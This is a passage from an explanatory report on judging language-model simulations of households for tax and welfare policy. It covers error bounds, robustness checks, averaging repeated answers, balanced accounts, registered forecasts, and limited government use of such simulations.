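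largest error = 2 × *B* × (mismatch without the policy + mismatch with it)

Here *B* is the furthest an outcome can be from the middle of its range, and each mismatch runs from 0, when the old and new cases have the same distribution, to 1, when their distributions don't overlap. If weekly hours can range from 0 to 60, *B* is 30. With a mismatch of 0.05 in each group, the error could be as large as 6 hours, more than three times the effect in the OpenResearch trial. The real error would usually be much smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to defend in the cases where simulated people would be most useful.

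### What a policy reader should ask for

When a policy hasn't been tried, readers have to judge a simulation of it by checks that can reveal a wrong result, but passing those checks doesn't prove the result is correct.

| Check | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
| Several language models | A finding that comes from one model's quirks |
| Many random seeds | A lucky run |
| Reworded prompts | An effect of the phrasing |
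| Longer horizons | A temporary reaction that looks permanent |
| Balanced money flows | Gains paid for with money from nowhere |
| Simple baselines | A complicated method that adds nothing |
| Forecasts registered in advance | Memorised results, or settings chosen to fit them |

Changing the model, the seed and the wording shows whether a result is stable. The simulated Nepali town and Nakajima's cooperation games showed that all three matter. Computing time is no longer much of a reason to skip these checks, since thirty standard runs of *LLM Economist* would take about four days on one machine. But a stable result can still be wrong, because models with similar training tend to share mistakes.

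Researchers should also ask each simulated person the same question more than once and average the answers. In an artificial example with very noisy answers and a true effect of 0.30, Persson and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.02 from one answer per person and 0.28 from the average of 200. They expect five to ten answers per person to remove much of the noise in ordinary cases. Averaging is better suited to estimating an average effect than to simulating an economy, where households need to differ.

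A simulation should run long enough for its results to settle, which took about ten weeks for inequality in the Nepali town. It is just as important that the accounts balance at every step, with each payment to a household coming from taxes, borrowing, a donor or another household. Neither AgentSociety paper explains who paid for its basic income. Balanced accounts don't make behaviour realistic, however, as the flat wages in the Nepali town showed.

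A baseline can be as simple as assuming that nothing changes, or that a policy has no effect. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a more informative baseline, the equivalent sample size, which is the number of real records an ordinary algorithm would need to train on to predict as well as the language model. If that number is 200, a government could do as well by surveying 200 households, but if it is 50,000, the language model saves a great deal of work.

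Registered forecasts are the most demanding check, because the answer is not available to the researchers or in the model's training data. The forecast has to come before the results are public, and it has to be about the effect of a policy. Nakajima shows why the choice of target matters. The sixteen personas mostly passed a check, registered beforehand, that required average cooperation to be between 36% and 63%. But eight personas were designed to lean towards cooperating and eight to lean against it, and the two halves differed by 51 to 72 percentage points. An average near the middle was therefore largely a result of having equal numbers of each. Registration prevented the target from being changed later, but the check still tested little about how the personas responded to a change in the game.

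### Have governments used these simulations?

No government, central bank or international body appears to have published a tax or welfare decision that relied on language-model simulations. The closest official work comes from the Bank of Japan, where Takahashi, Otaka and Kato used language models as economic agents in *Potential Applications of Generative AI in Economic Simulations*. They describe their analyses as preliminary.

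Central banks do use older kinds of agent-based model. *Agent-based modeling at central banks* (2025), published by the Bank of England, says that policymakers increasingly draw on a wide range of models, including these. They are attractive because they can include very different households and firms and can produce booms and busts. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says that central banks were also early users of machine learning for statistics, research and policy. None of these uses requires a language model to simulate taxpayers. For taxes and benefits, governments still rely on microsimulation.

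A finance ministry could be trying language-model simulations privately, since governments don't publish all of their internal analysis. If a ministry uses such a simulation to defend a tax, outsiders can check it only if the ministry releases the prompts, the model names and the results of every run.
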